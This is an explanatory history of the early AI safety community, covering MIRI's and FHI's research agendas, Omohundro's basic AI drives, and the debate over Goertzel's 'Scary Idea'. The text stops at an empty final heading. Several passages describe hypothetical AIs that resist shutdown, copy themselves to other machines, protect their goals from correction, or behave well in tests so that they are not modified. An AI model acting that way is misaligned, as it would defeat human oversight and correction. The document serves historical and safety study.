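# Research agendas and internal debates of the early AI safety community

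## Who the early AI safety community were and what they feared

The early AI safety community was a loose group of researchers, writers and donors who, from about 2000 to 2015, studied how people might keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Its two main institutions were the Singularity Institute in California, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. Much of the discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs, above all on the forum LessWrong. Because no such machines existed yet, members argued from decision theory, economics and thought experiments. They feared that after the first one was built, humanity might never again be able to decide its own future, and they disagreed, often sharply, about what to do.

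### From mailing lists to institutes

The fear was older than the community. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in 1993 as "the Singularity". Many of those who took it seriously met on the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. Extropians were transhumanists who hoped that technology would extend human lifespan and ability far beyond their present limits. The economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and a self-taught teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote there. By 2000 Yudkowsky had launched his own list, SL4.

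In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, Yudkowsky talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation. They founded the Singularity Institute that July. For years it did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's own research. It hired an executive director in 2004, and in February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000. Between 2005 and 2007, Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc worked with Yudkowsky at various times on the mathematics of self-modifying machines. They published almost none of this work, partly because they did not want to help anyone build such a machine sooner.

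The public knew the institute mainly through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began in 2006 and gave the tiny organisation access to investors and technologists. At an event Thiel and the institute co-hosted, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel's venture fund became an early investor. Ben Goertzel, who was building AGI himself, was also the institute's director of research for a time.

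The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, traces the Oxford institute to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift up to then. Bostrom had heard that Martin meant to fund research on the future and made his case to the development office. A small part of the money paid for a few people for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the funding from Martin's school at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. In the early years, that supported three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

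Few of those researchers worked on AI. FHI's first big project was a European study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg, one of the three, who does not claim to be unbiased, admits that staff sometimes wrote on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. FHI brought Yudkowsky to speak at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but AI became a main subject only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In March 2012 the two institutes were still the only sizeable ones in the world working mainly on risks to humanity's survival.

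The wider community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that FHI helped to start in November 2006. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for it, and Yudkowsky posted almost daily on probability, cognitive bias, ethics and AI. Those essays became the seed of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Yudkowsky wrote about human reasoning because he thought people would have to get AI safety right by thinking in advance, since nobody could run a series of trial superintelligences and keep the one that worked. He had also found that audiences could not follow this argument without the groundwork.

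### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who became the most influential advocate of caution, wanted from 1996 to 2000 to see a superintelligence of any design built as soon as possible, by whatever methods looked promising and preferably through many projects at once. He assumed that such a mind would be too smart to go wrong. In 2000 he began to work full time on how to give an AI a morality. A year later he still regarded this as a contingency plan, and he meant to start programming as soon as he had funding.

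In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he broke with his earlier views in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but had not taken in that a good argument for a gamble doesn't change its outcome. As he put it, "Nature was allowed to kill me". He concluded that he had to stop and say that he did not know how to build AGI safely. He adds that he lost standing by doing so among AGI researchers, who respected people with code, or at least with a plan to write some.

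Legg replied in the comments beneath the essay that trying to work out safety without a concrete AGI design would probably mean missing important things. He added that it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so whoever insisted on doing it first would lose the race to someone less careful. Another commenter answered that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. That is a fair answer to the objection about speed, but it doesn't address Legg's other objection, that theory developed without a real system may turn out to be about the wrong one. Several of the community's later disputes were versions of this exchange.

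### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine able to handle the range of tasks a human can. A program that could beat every chess grandmaster, learn bookkeeping from a manual and then run a shop would be an AGI, but one that could only play chess would not.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as large as possible. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why an agent needs one using the example of a chess robot that must also play checkers and weigh one game against the other. If a win at chess counts 3 and a win at checkers counts 1, the robot should give up a chess win only for more than three wins at checkers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability given that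 action.

*Friendly AI*, capitalized to mark the technical sense, is an AGI designed so that its goals stay good for humans even as it improves itself. A Friendly medical AI that rewrote its own planning software, for example, would still try to cure patients afterwards. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe the design features that would produce a benevolent machine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) addressed the separate question of what exactly a Friendly AI should aim at.

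An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which an AI improves its own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier. For example, if a program doubles the speed of its own search for improvements, it finds the next speed-up in half the time.

A *hard takeoff* is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to notice and correct, as when engineers leave a promising system running on Friday and return on Monday to one that can outwit them. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a summary of his position, Yudkowsky calculated that a processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered that range narrow compared with the range of steps a computer might need, so he saw no reason to expect the process to follow a human timetable. He added that a takeoff lasting two years would support the case for worry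 as well as one lasting a weekend. Hanson disputed the speed at length.

### Two premises

Most of the community accepted that intelligence does not by itself bring good goals. Bostrom named this the *orthogonality thesis* in 2012, stating that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In his best-known illustration, which predates the name and which Ough (2025) retells in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, someone gives a powerful AI the task of improving a paperclip factory's output. The AI improves itself to do this, and ends up turning first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip plants. It makes no mistake in its reasoning and has extensive knowledge of human beings, but nothing in its utility function gives that knowledge any weight.

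The thesis contradicts the younger Yudkowsky's assumption that a clever enough mind would be a good one. But it is only a claim about what is possible, so a reader can accept that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist and still expect the machines people build, and select for usefulness, to have tolerable goals. To argue that AI was dangerous, the community also claimed that bad goals were likely. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, restated this claim in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012): the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible, so a utility function will miss them unless someone takes great care. Karnofsky thought the argument as a whole skipped important steps. Yudkowsky's 2008 summary offers a mechanism for one of them, in which researchers with shallow insight build a system that modifies itself haphazardly,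 and its goals drift until it is clever enough to modify itself without error. Whatever goals it has at that point become permanent.

The other premise is that almost any goal gives an advanced system reason to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its utility function from being changed, as Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives*. Bostrom later generalised this argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. These aims are "instrumental" because the machine pursues them as means to its goal and need not value them for themselves.

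In a ten-minute talk in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that self-improving systems of every architecture will tend to become rational economic agents with explicit utility functions. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by its own preferences. A theorem in economics shows that an agent is open to losses of this kind, with nothing gained in return, if it does not act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection remove such faults only when a competitor happens to exploit them. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them, and would have reason to, because each one wastes resources it could use for its goal.

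An agent with a utility function has a reason to protect that function from change, because a future self with different goals would work against its present ones. Yudkowsky's example was that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The utility function might refer to its own stored contents, so that the agent scores well by altering them. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. In a conflict, an agent might also gain by visibly adding a desire for revenge, since that makes its threats believable.

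The argument is weakest where it applies the theorem to real machines. The theorem describes an agent whose preferences are fully consistent. It does not show that a system that starts out with inconsistent learned habits will reorganise itself into such an agent, and in 2008 there was no system to test this on.

### The chess program and the off switch

Omohundro's favourite example was a robot built only to play chess. He told the conference that unless its makers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

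This could follow without any instinct for survival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. Its owner is reaching for the switch. If the robot does nothing, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will be shut down, so it can expect 100 wins. If it copies itself to another computer, the chance of a final shutdown falls to 20 per cent, but the copying uses computing time worth ten wins. Copying is therefore worth 800 less 10, or 790. The robot copies itself because it can't win games while it is off, even though its utility function has no term for staying alive.

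The system's makers might add a penalty for copying, but a list of forbidden acts helps only if it is complete. Omohundro considered a similar proposal, a built-in revulsion against self-modification, and argued that a capable system would look for a way around it, for example by building a second machine to do what it could not do itself.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from a project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being switched off. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the positions and moves its programmers defined. More computing power lets the program search more deeply, but it will never find "disable the switch" because that is not a chess move. This is correct for ordinary chess engines, and to that extent it is misleading to talk of a "chess program"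 that resists shutdown. But Omohundro was writing about systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. His robot has a model that includes the switch, its owner and other computers, and it counts games it has not yet begun. The essay itself raises the rejoinder that a programmer might widen the search space. The objection would then no longer apply, and what would matter is how much of the world the system represents and how far ahead it plans.

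Omohundro thought his point about basic AI drives was simple. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces it to a single sentence about chess and being turned off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, while very smart adults still disputed it and some had shouted at Omohundro during lectures.

### Chronology, 2008 to 2016

- March 2008: Omohundro presents his argument at the first AGI conference, in Memphis.
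- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the speed of takeoff on Overcoming Bias. MIRI later reissues the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
- 2009: LessWrong opens.
- 2010: Goertzel attacks what he calls the institute's "Scary Idea", that building AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end humanity.
- January 2011: FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* circulates there.
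- 2011: Dewey proposes agents that learn which utility function is right.
- 2012: Karnofsky publishes his critique of the Singularity Institute. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom publish a study of AI that only answers questions.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI, and its researchers and critics argue over whether mathematical proof is the right strategy.
- 2014: *Superintelligence* appears and becomes a bestseller. MIRI sets out its technical agenda.
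- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, gathers AI researchers and safety advocates in Puerto Rico in January. OpenAI starts in December.
- 2016: Researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities publish a list of concrete safety problems in machine learning.

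## Two research programmes of the Singularity Institute compared

The Singularity Institute published two lists of research it wanted done. The first, from about 2007, covers eight areas and mixes mathematics with practical tools and tests, because the institute then meant to build an AGI itself. Luke Muehlhauser published the second around the start of 2012, soon after becoming executive director. He kept most of the mathematical questions and added many about strategy, but dropped the plans for writing and testing software.

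### Dating the first list

The earlier list is the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011). The surviving copy was posted by a blogger on 7 April 2011, but the text is several years older. *Research Areas* discusses a 2006 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, so it dates from 2006 or later. It also describes Moshe Looks's research as recent, and Looks developed a program-learning system called MOSES for a doctorate in 2006.

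The paper describes the AGI design of Goertzel's company, Novamente, as proprietary but doesn't mention OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of Novamente's code in 2008 with the institute's money. The institute would probably have included OpenCog in a list of its tools if it had already been funding the project, so the most likely date is 2007. That year the institute also announced a plan on its blog to combine mathematics with experiments on MOSES. A 2011 LessWrong discussion, *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, preserves parts of the plan (SIAI was the institute's usual abbreviation).

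The institute divided its work into two phases. In Phase I it would develop theory, make tools and compare existing AGI designs. In Phase II its "central focus" would be designing and engineering an AGI. Of the 23 projects on the list, ten are theoretical, nine concern tools and tests, and four concern the design of the AGI.

### The theoretical areas

Area 1 was the mathematics of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter had proposed a formal definition, which gives an agent π the score

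Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The institute wanted to connect the definition with intelligence tests that people could actually run.

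The institute also wanted a formal definition of Friendly AI, since nobody can prove a theorem about ethical behaviour without first defining it. In 2006 Legg had tried and failed to prove that there are limits on how far anyone can guarantee such behaviour in future AIs, but the institute thought the approach worth pursuing. Two more projects concerned self-modification: a reflective decision theory, which would describe how a program should decide whether to rewrite its own code, and a study of when an AGI's goals survive the rewriting.

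In Area 2 the institute proposed a shared vocabulary for comparing AGI designs and a developmental psychology for machines. It expected the first AGI to resemble an artificial baby that people would have to teach, and it did not know how such a machine's moral learning would depend on its other learning. Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had begun to adapt Jean Piaget's stages of child development to AI. Their paper *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* argued that an ethical intelligence should act on a coherent system of principles that it has also experienced in practice. On this view, telling a young AGI to share would not be enough if it never saw anyone do so.

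Area 3 dealt with the goals themselves. Yudkowsky had given only an informal description of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The institute wanted to state mathematically when a group of people would have such a collective wish. It planned to draw on happiness research and political philosophy for a formal account of good outcomes. It also planned to use game theory to predict how self-modifying AIs would behave towards one another.

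### The tools and the tests

Area 4 consisted of three existing open-source projects. One of them, AGISim, was a simulated three-dimensional world. According to SourceForge's *Artificial General Intelligence Sim*, its developers built it with a game engine, and AI-controlled and human-controlled characters could meet there in real time. The developers registered the project with SourceForge in May 2004, and the software was usable but unfinished when the institute wrote its list. Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* uses AGISim for a thought experiment about how the parts of Novamente's design would work together to control a character's body.

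Lojban was a constructed language with hundreds of speakers and a grammar derived from predicate logic, the formal language of "all", "some" and "if". The English instruction "move the blocks near the wall" might mean moving the blocks that are already near the wall, or moving some blocks to a place near it. Lojban uses a different structure for each meaning, so the speaker has to choose one. A parser for the language already existed. The institute wanted to modify it to produce logical formulas, so that people could instruct a logic-based AGI, including in ethics, with less risk of misunderstanding.

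The last of the three was Mizar, a database of mathematics in a format that was hard for theorem-proving programs to use. The institute estimated that one qualified person could translate it into a standard logical format in six months. The institute saw this as a step towards AGIs that understood the algorithms in their own source code.

Area 5 was far more ambitious. Its goal was a programming language that was fast enough for an AGI and let programmers prove that their code matched its design. The institute knew of no language that did both. With such a language, engineers could attempt a provably correct operating system, starting with a version of Unix. The institute did not expect to complete projects of this size alone, but hoped to work out the designs and then recruit partners.

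Area 6 covered tests. In one, an AI would watch short films generated in AGISim and answer simple questions in English about what had happened. In others, it would play tag or copy a structure made of blocks. The institute also wanted to adapt human IQ tests for machines with different bodies and senses, but it was most interested in ethics tests, which would place an AGI among other characters to assess how it treated them.

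Area 7 was a systematic comparison of existing AGI designs. Area 8 consisted of components that any AGI might need, beginning with faster ways to handle uncertainty. Exact probability calculations soon become unmanageable, since a full probability table for 30 yes-or-no facts has 2^30 entries, about a billion. Another component was program learning of the kind Looks had studied. This method scores a population of candidate programs, estimates which features the best ones share, and uses that estimate to generate new ones. At the time it could find only fairly simple programs. The institute also wanted a program that could reason about its own behaviour and rewrite itself accordingly.

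The 2007 blog plan included a first experiment in which MOSES would try to improve its own method of learning. The institute expected the result to fall far short of human intelligence, but it expected to learn from it about more ambitious systems. It sought money to hire two researchers, one for the practical side and one for the mathematics.

### Will it keep its goals?

The institute considered goal stability a deep mathematical problem. It pointed out that making stability one of the AGI's top-level goals would not be enough. A program could aim to preserve its goals and still misjudge how rewriting its own code would affect them.

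A theorem about goal preservation might work by induction. Call the first program A0 and its goal G. Suppose mathematicians find a condition C such that any program that has goal G and meets C accepts only rewrites of itself that keep G and also meet C. If A0 meets C, so does its successor A1, then A2, and so on. Without the requirement that each successor meet C, the guarantee would cover only the first rewrite. A successful proof would hold for the millionth version as firmly as for the first, even if that version was much more intelligent than the people who had checked the proof.

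However, the proof would apply to a design, and engineers would still have to show that the running code matched it. The languages and operating systems of Area 5 were meant for this purpose. The theorem also would not show that G was a good goal, or that any program fast enough to be useful could meet condition C.

An AGISim test would start with a running program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers ask an AGI to build a tower without taking other characters' blocks. They let it rewrite its learning code and then run the new version in 1,000 varied scenes, and it never takes another character's block. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.003. The testers could therefore be fairly confident that it fails in fewer than three such scenes in a thousand.

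This result would reflect any bugs in the actual program that affected its behaviour in those scenes. It could also reveal a mistake in the definition of the goal. If the designers had defined stealing as pulling a block from someone's hand, an agent that took blocks from the floor beside their owner would satisfy the theorem but fail the test. However, the figure of three in a thousand holds only for this version and similar scenes. The testers would have to start again after the next rewrite, and a much more capable version might recognise the simulation and behave well to avoid having its goals corrected, for the reasons Omohundro gave.

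The institute wrote that such tests offered no "absolute guarantee" of safety but would be far more rigorous than any assessment then available, and it wanted them to become a standard part of AGI research. Its original programme had a use for both proofs and tests, because proofs could cover future versions that nobody could test, and tests could catch errors in the proofs' assumptions.

### OpenCog and Goertzel's title

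According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research in September 2007. In January 2008 the institute began paying a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, to work on OpenCog. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* names the institute as a founding sponsor and major funder, while Novamente supplied staff and other resources. In summer 2008, Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related biology project, according to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008).

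In an October 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel wrote that he had never directed any of the Singularity Institute's research except OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, he said, and occasional talks about working in a more unified way came to nothing. His job title thus suggests more control over the programme than he had. Still, much of the applied half of *Research Areas* resembles his own work, including AGISim, the teaching of young AGIs and the probabilistic methods. That half depended heavily on Goertzel and his company.

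The alliance was also odd because Yudkowsky had written in January 2005 that everyone would die if Novamente ever succeeded. A member of the institute later downplayed the arrangement, writing that Goertzel had never received a salary and that the funding had been executive director Tyler Emerson's idea.

Emerson left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar became president that February. Goertzel dates the decline of the relationship to this change. The institute still presented OpenCog as the umbrella for its applied research that year in *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), from the student programme Google Summer of Code. At some point it decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus. Goertzel gave up the title after a delay and remained an adviser.

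By then OpenCog was far from complete. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel estimated that about 40 per cent of the design was finished, depending on how one measured it. Novamente had chosen that part mainly for its usefulness in commercial projects, and Goertzel would have chosen differently for an AGI. The institute had therefore withdrawn well before there was a full system to test its ideas on.

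### Why the experiments stopped

In the 2011 discussion on LessWrong, a sceptical potential donor asked what had become of the plan to run MOSES on itself. A former visiting fellow replied that this had been Goertzel's work and that the institute had dropped it after he left. The fellow had also heard that the people then in charge considered practical experiments too unsafe. This claim is second-hand, but it agrees with the IEET essay, in which Goertzel attributes the lack of practical AGI work to the institute's "Scary Idea" about AGI that has not been proven safe.

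Other participants in *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program* considered that danger almost irrelevant. One expected improvements in practical AI to be nearly useless for Friendly AI. Another argued that some methods, including evolutionary ones, might produce an AGI but could never produce a Friendly one. That objection applied to MOSES, an evolutionary system that the institute had planned to study as an example of self-modification.

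A critic replied that nobody could design a safe aeroplane without knowing how to make one that flies. The answer was that everyone already knows a safe aeroplane is one that doesn't kill people, whereas with AI the moral question is unsolved. This is a good reason to study goals before building anything, but it does not show that the study can go on indefinitely without engineering knowledge. The critic had claimed only that theory would eventually reach a limit, and admitted not knowing where.

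Money was a further constraint. In February 2011, staff told GiveWell that the institute spent around $500,000 a year in total, and that a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year (Karnofsky 2011). On its existing budget, the institute could not have made much progress on new operating systems, even with partners. It had also abandoned a tool before, a programming language called Flare that it sponsored between 2001 and 2003, until Yudkowsky decided that this was the wrong problem to solve.

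The work that replaced the experiments was almost entirely theoretical. In December 2009 the institute invited applications for short research visits, and *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* suggests papers on the speed of takeoff, the economics of AI software and the kinds of goal system that could easily arise. By the time of the GiveWell interview, researchers were working on decision theory and on models of friendliness. One of their main questions, as staff put it to Karnofsky, was how to build something that could keep modifying its source code "while holding a constant overall goal". This was the goal-stability problem from *Research Areas*, but the new work included no simulated world in which to test an answer.

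### Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. The institute wanted to concentrate on Friendly AI research, so in its 2011 strategic plan it considered moving its rationality training to another organisation. Researchers often asked the institute what they should work on. In an early version of *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser wrote that it had never published a clear answer, so the eight-area page evidently no longer counted as one.

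The new list drew on notes by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute. It has 29 entries in three groups: ten on safe architectures, seven on safe goals and twelve on strategy.

| Subject | Singularity Institute, about 2007 | Muehlhauser, about 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals under self-modification | A theory of when goals survive rewriting | Reflective decision theory, and goals that survive a change in the AI's picture of the world |
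| Reasoning under uncertainty | Approximations for working software | Ideal theories, and approximations a computer could run |
| Human values | Formal CEV and formal accounts of good outcomes | Seven questions about what to extrapolate, from whom and how |
| Ethics and intelligence tests | AGISim scenes, IQ tests, questions about films | None |
| Safe software | Provably correct languages and operating systems | None |
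| Communication and mathematical data | Lojban and Mizar | None |
| Program learning | Extensions of Looks's methods | None |
| Confinement | None | Boxed AIs and Oracle AI |
| Strategy | None | Arms races, forecasting, funding, relations with governments |

The list's entries on architectures went further into the theory of an ideal reasoner. One asked how an AI should treat mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. Another came from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, who noticed that an AI might lose its goal without rewriting it. For example, an AI might have the task of keeping a tank full of water and a model of the world that treats water as a basic substance. If it later adopts a model that contains only particles, its old utility function may no longer determine what counts as water. The induction described above would not detect this, because the formula for the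 goal does not change when it loses its meaning.

Muehlhauser also questioned the project's basic aim. *Research Areas* had assumed that the institute would design an AGI with good goals. Muehlhauser asked whether Friendly AI and CEV were coherent ideas, and whether it might be better to build an Oracle AI, a very capable system that only answers questions. If human researchers could not settle in time what is valuable, they might need rules for acting under moral uncertainty instead.

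The strategy group had no counterpart in the earlier list. It included the questions of how to prevent an arms race between governments, whether uploading should come before AGI, and which results were safe to publish. These questions matter even to someone who expects other people to build the first AGI. By 2012 that was a reasonable expectation for the institute, which had half a million dollars a year and no programmers on an AGI project.

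None of the 29 entries proposes an experiment on an existing program. The earlier list included tasks that the institute could assign to a new employee and easily check for completion, such as the six-month translation of Mizar. Muehlhauser warned that stating each problem precisely was part of the work, and called the later list only a first step. Readers could learn from it what the institute was confused about, but not which tasks to start on.

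Muehlhauser also did not rank the entries. He admitted in the introduction that "our intervention priorities are unclear", and asked whether researchers should work on controlling AI or on strategy, and whether AI was more urgent than threats such as synthetic biology. He suggested it might even be better to spend seven years raising money and improving people's reasoning, and then recruit researchers for the remaining three years of the decade.

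The practical approach continued outside the institute. In February 2012 Goertzel published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* with Joel Pitt, whom the institute had paid to work on OpenCog four years earlier. Goertzel and Pitt thought it unlikely that anyone would ever find a way to guarantee an advanced AGI's friendliness, and looked instead for ways to improve the odds while development went ahead.

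## Must AGI be proved safe before anyone builds it?

Goertzel and Pitt were rejecting what Goertzel (2010) had called the "Scary Idea" in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defined it as the claim that progress towards AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably cause the involuntary end of the human race. He wrote the essay in October 2010 because people influenced by the institute had filled the comments on a post about his AGI project with hopes that it would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely certain of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

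In the essay, which the IEET also published, Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, as could nanotechnology or biotechnology, but he rejected the claim that it was highly likely to. He also rejected the practical consequence of the Scary Idea, that people should stop building AGI and publishing theories of how to build it. If AGI is only risky, people can weigh the danger against the benefits, including help against other dangerous technologies.

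Goertzel looked for a written argument for the Scary Idea and found none, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He put one together himself from conversations and online posts. Some LessWrong readers thought his version matched what they had been reading for years, and others sent him lists of links. In March 2012, Muehlhauser conceded in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction.

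### The four premises

Goertzel's reconstruction has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
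4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably Friendly will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Together, the four premises imply that an AGI built without a proof of safety will probably improve itself beyond anyone's control, and will probably become one of the many kinds of mind that do not value people. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other three.

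The argument supports words like "almost certain" only if every step is highly probable. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to each of three steps: a hard takeoff occurs, the AGI's values are then badly wrong, and this causes human extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. With 30 per cent at each step, it is below 3 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration, as the institute had not published its own. One persistent critic on LessWrong asked where the institute's formulas, variables and probability estimates were.

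### Would anyone build a random mind?

In 2010 Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave a guest lecture to a class that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. By Goertzel's account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI not carefully based on an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that he wanted to build an AGI with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. Salamon answered that even so, the risk was not zero and the stakes were very high.

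Goertzel's reply refutes the premise as he had stated it. We can't learn which minds engineers will make by counting the possible ones, just as we can't learn whether a car will run by counting the possible arrangements of metal. But cars run because engineers know which arrangements work and have tested them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Goertzel's essay pointed out that nobody writes accounting programs at random, yet they still have bugs in whatever parts their programmers failed to test. A self-improving AGI would probably have bugs too, including in the parts meant to stop it from killing people. When someone asked why the machine couldn't repair itself, the answer was that a system with a bug in its utility function would not fix that bug, because it would evaluate every repair using the faulty function.

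Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, answered Goertzel directly in a 2012 draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. Sotala argued that an AGI would have a hard time forming a humanlike model of the world. For example, it might learn to use the word "harm" correctly in every case its teachers showed it, but still group new cases in a way no person would. A carefully taught AGI that has learned something slightly different from what its teachers intended is a more realistic danger than a random mind.

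Goertzel also doubted that a very intelligent system would keep an absurd goal. He and Muehlhauser argued about a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and Muehlhauser said he didn't know what that meant. Pressed further, Goertzel argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so any real intelligence would run partly on other processes, which would gradually shift its goals. He thought that if such a system could revise its goals in light of experience, it would be very unlikely to end up making Mickey Mouse images. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the institute had none for the opposite view.

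Muehlhauser relied on Omohundro's argument that an agent has reason to protect its utility function. Goertzel thought this held only where separate AIs competed for resources. A commenter replied that competition was unnecessary, because an agent with any goal can expect to achieve more of it by becoming more capable. That is correct for an agent that chooses its actions by reasoning from its goals, but Goertzel doubted whether real systems would be such agents. His own answer creates a difficulty for his plan, because if experience can wear away a foolish goal, it might also wear away the friendly goals he wanted to give his AGI.

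Another commenter defended a stronger claim, that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AGI that killed off humanity would lose the gains from cooperating with it indefinitely. Economists have a similar theorem, the principle of comparative advantage, which shows that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with less productive partners. Other readers pointed out that this principle only compares trading with a partner to ignoring them. Suppose an AGI gains 5 units by trading with a town, nothing by ignoring it, and 50 by turning it into factories. Comparative advantage gives the AGI a reason to trade with the town rather than ignore it, but no reason to forgo the factories.

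### Is human value fragile?

Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust. They have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing along with AGI and other technology.

One LessWrong reader thought Goertzel had misplaced the problem. The reader's main worry was the difficulty of building a roughly human value system, not the chance that it would fall apart once it was running. Most AGI programmers, the reader thought, underestimate that difficulty and settle for makeshift solutions. Goertzel accepted much of this later in the same essay, where he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting". He argued from this that nobody could define it precisely enough for a proof, while the reader took it as a reason for more care.

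Other readers questioned Yudkowsky's claim that value is complex, which he based largely on the many separate things people care about. One pointed to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from repeating one short formula. The example shows that something that looks complicated can have a simple source, but not that ethics has one. Even if ethics does, the builders of an AGI would still have to find it.

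History also supports Goertzel's view less than he supposed. Everyone who took part in past changes of values had a human brain, depended on other people and could suffer from the results. A machine might start with similar values but have none of these constraints to keep its values close to human ones. Goertzel's plan to raise an AGI among people can be seen as an attempt to supply some of these constraints, so much of his case depends on how well the plan would work.

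### How fast could a machine improve itself?

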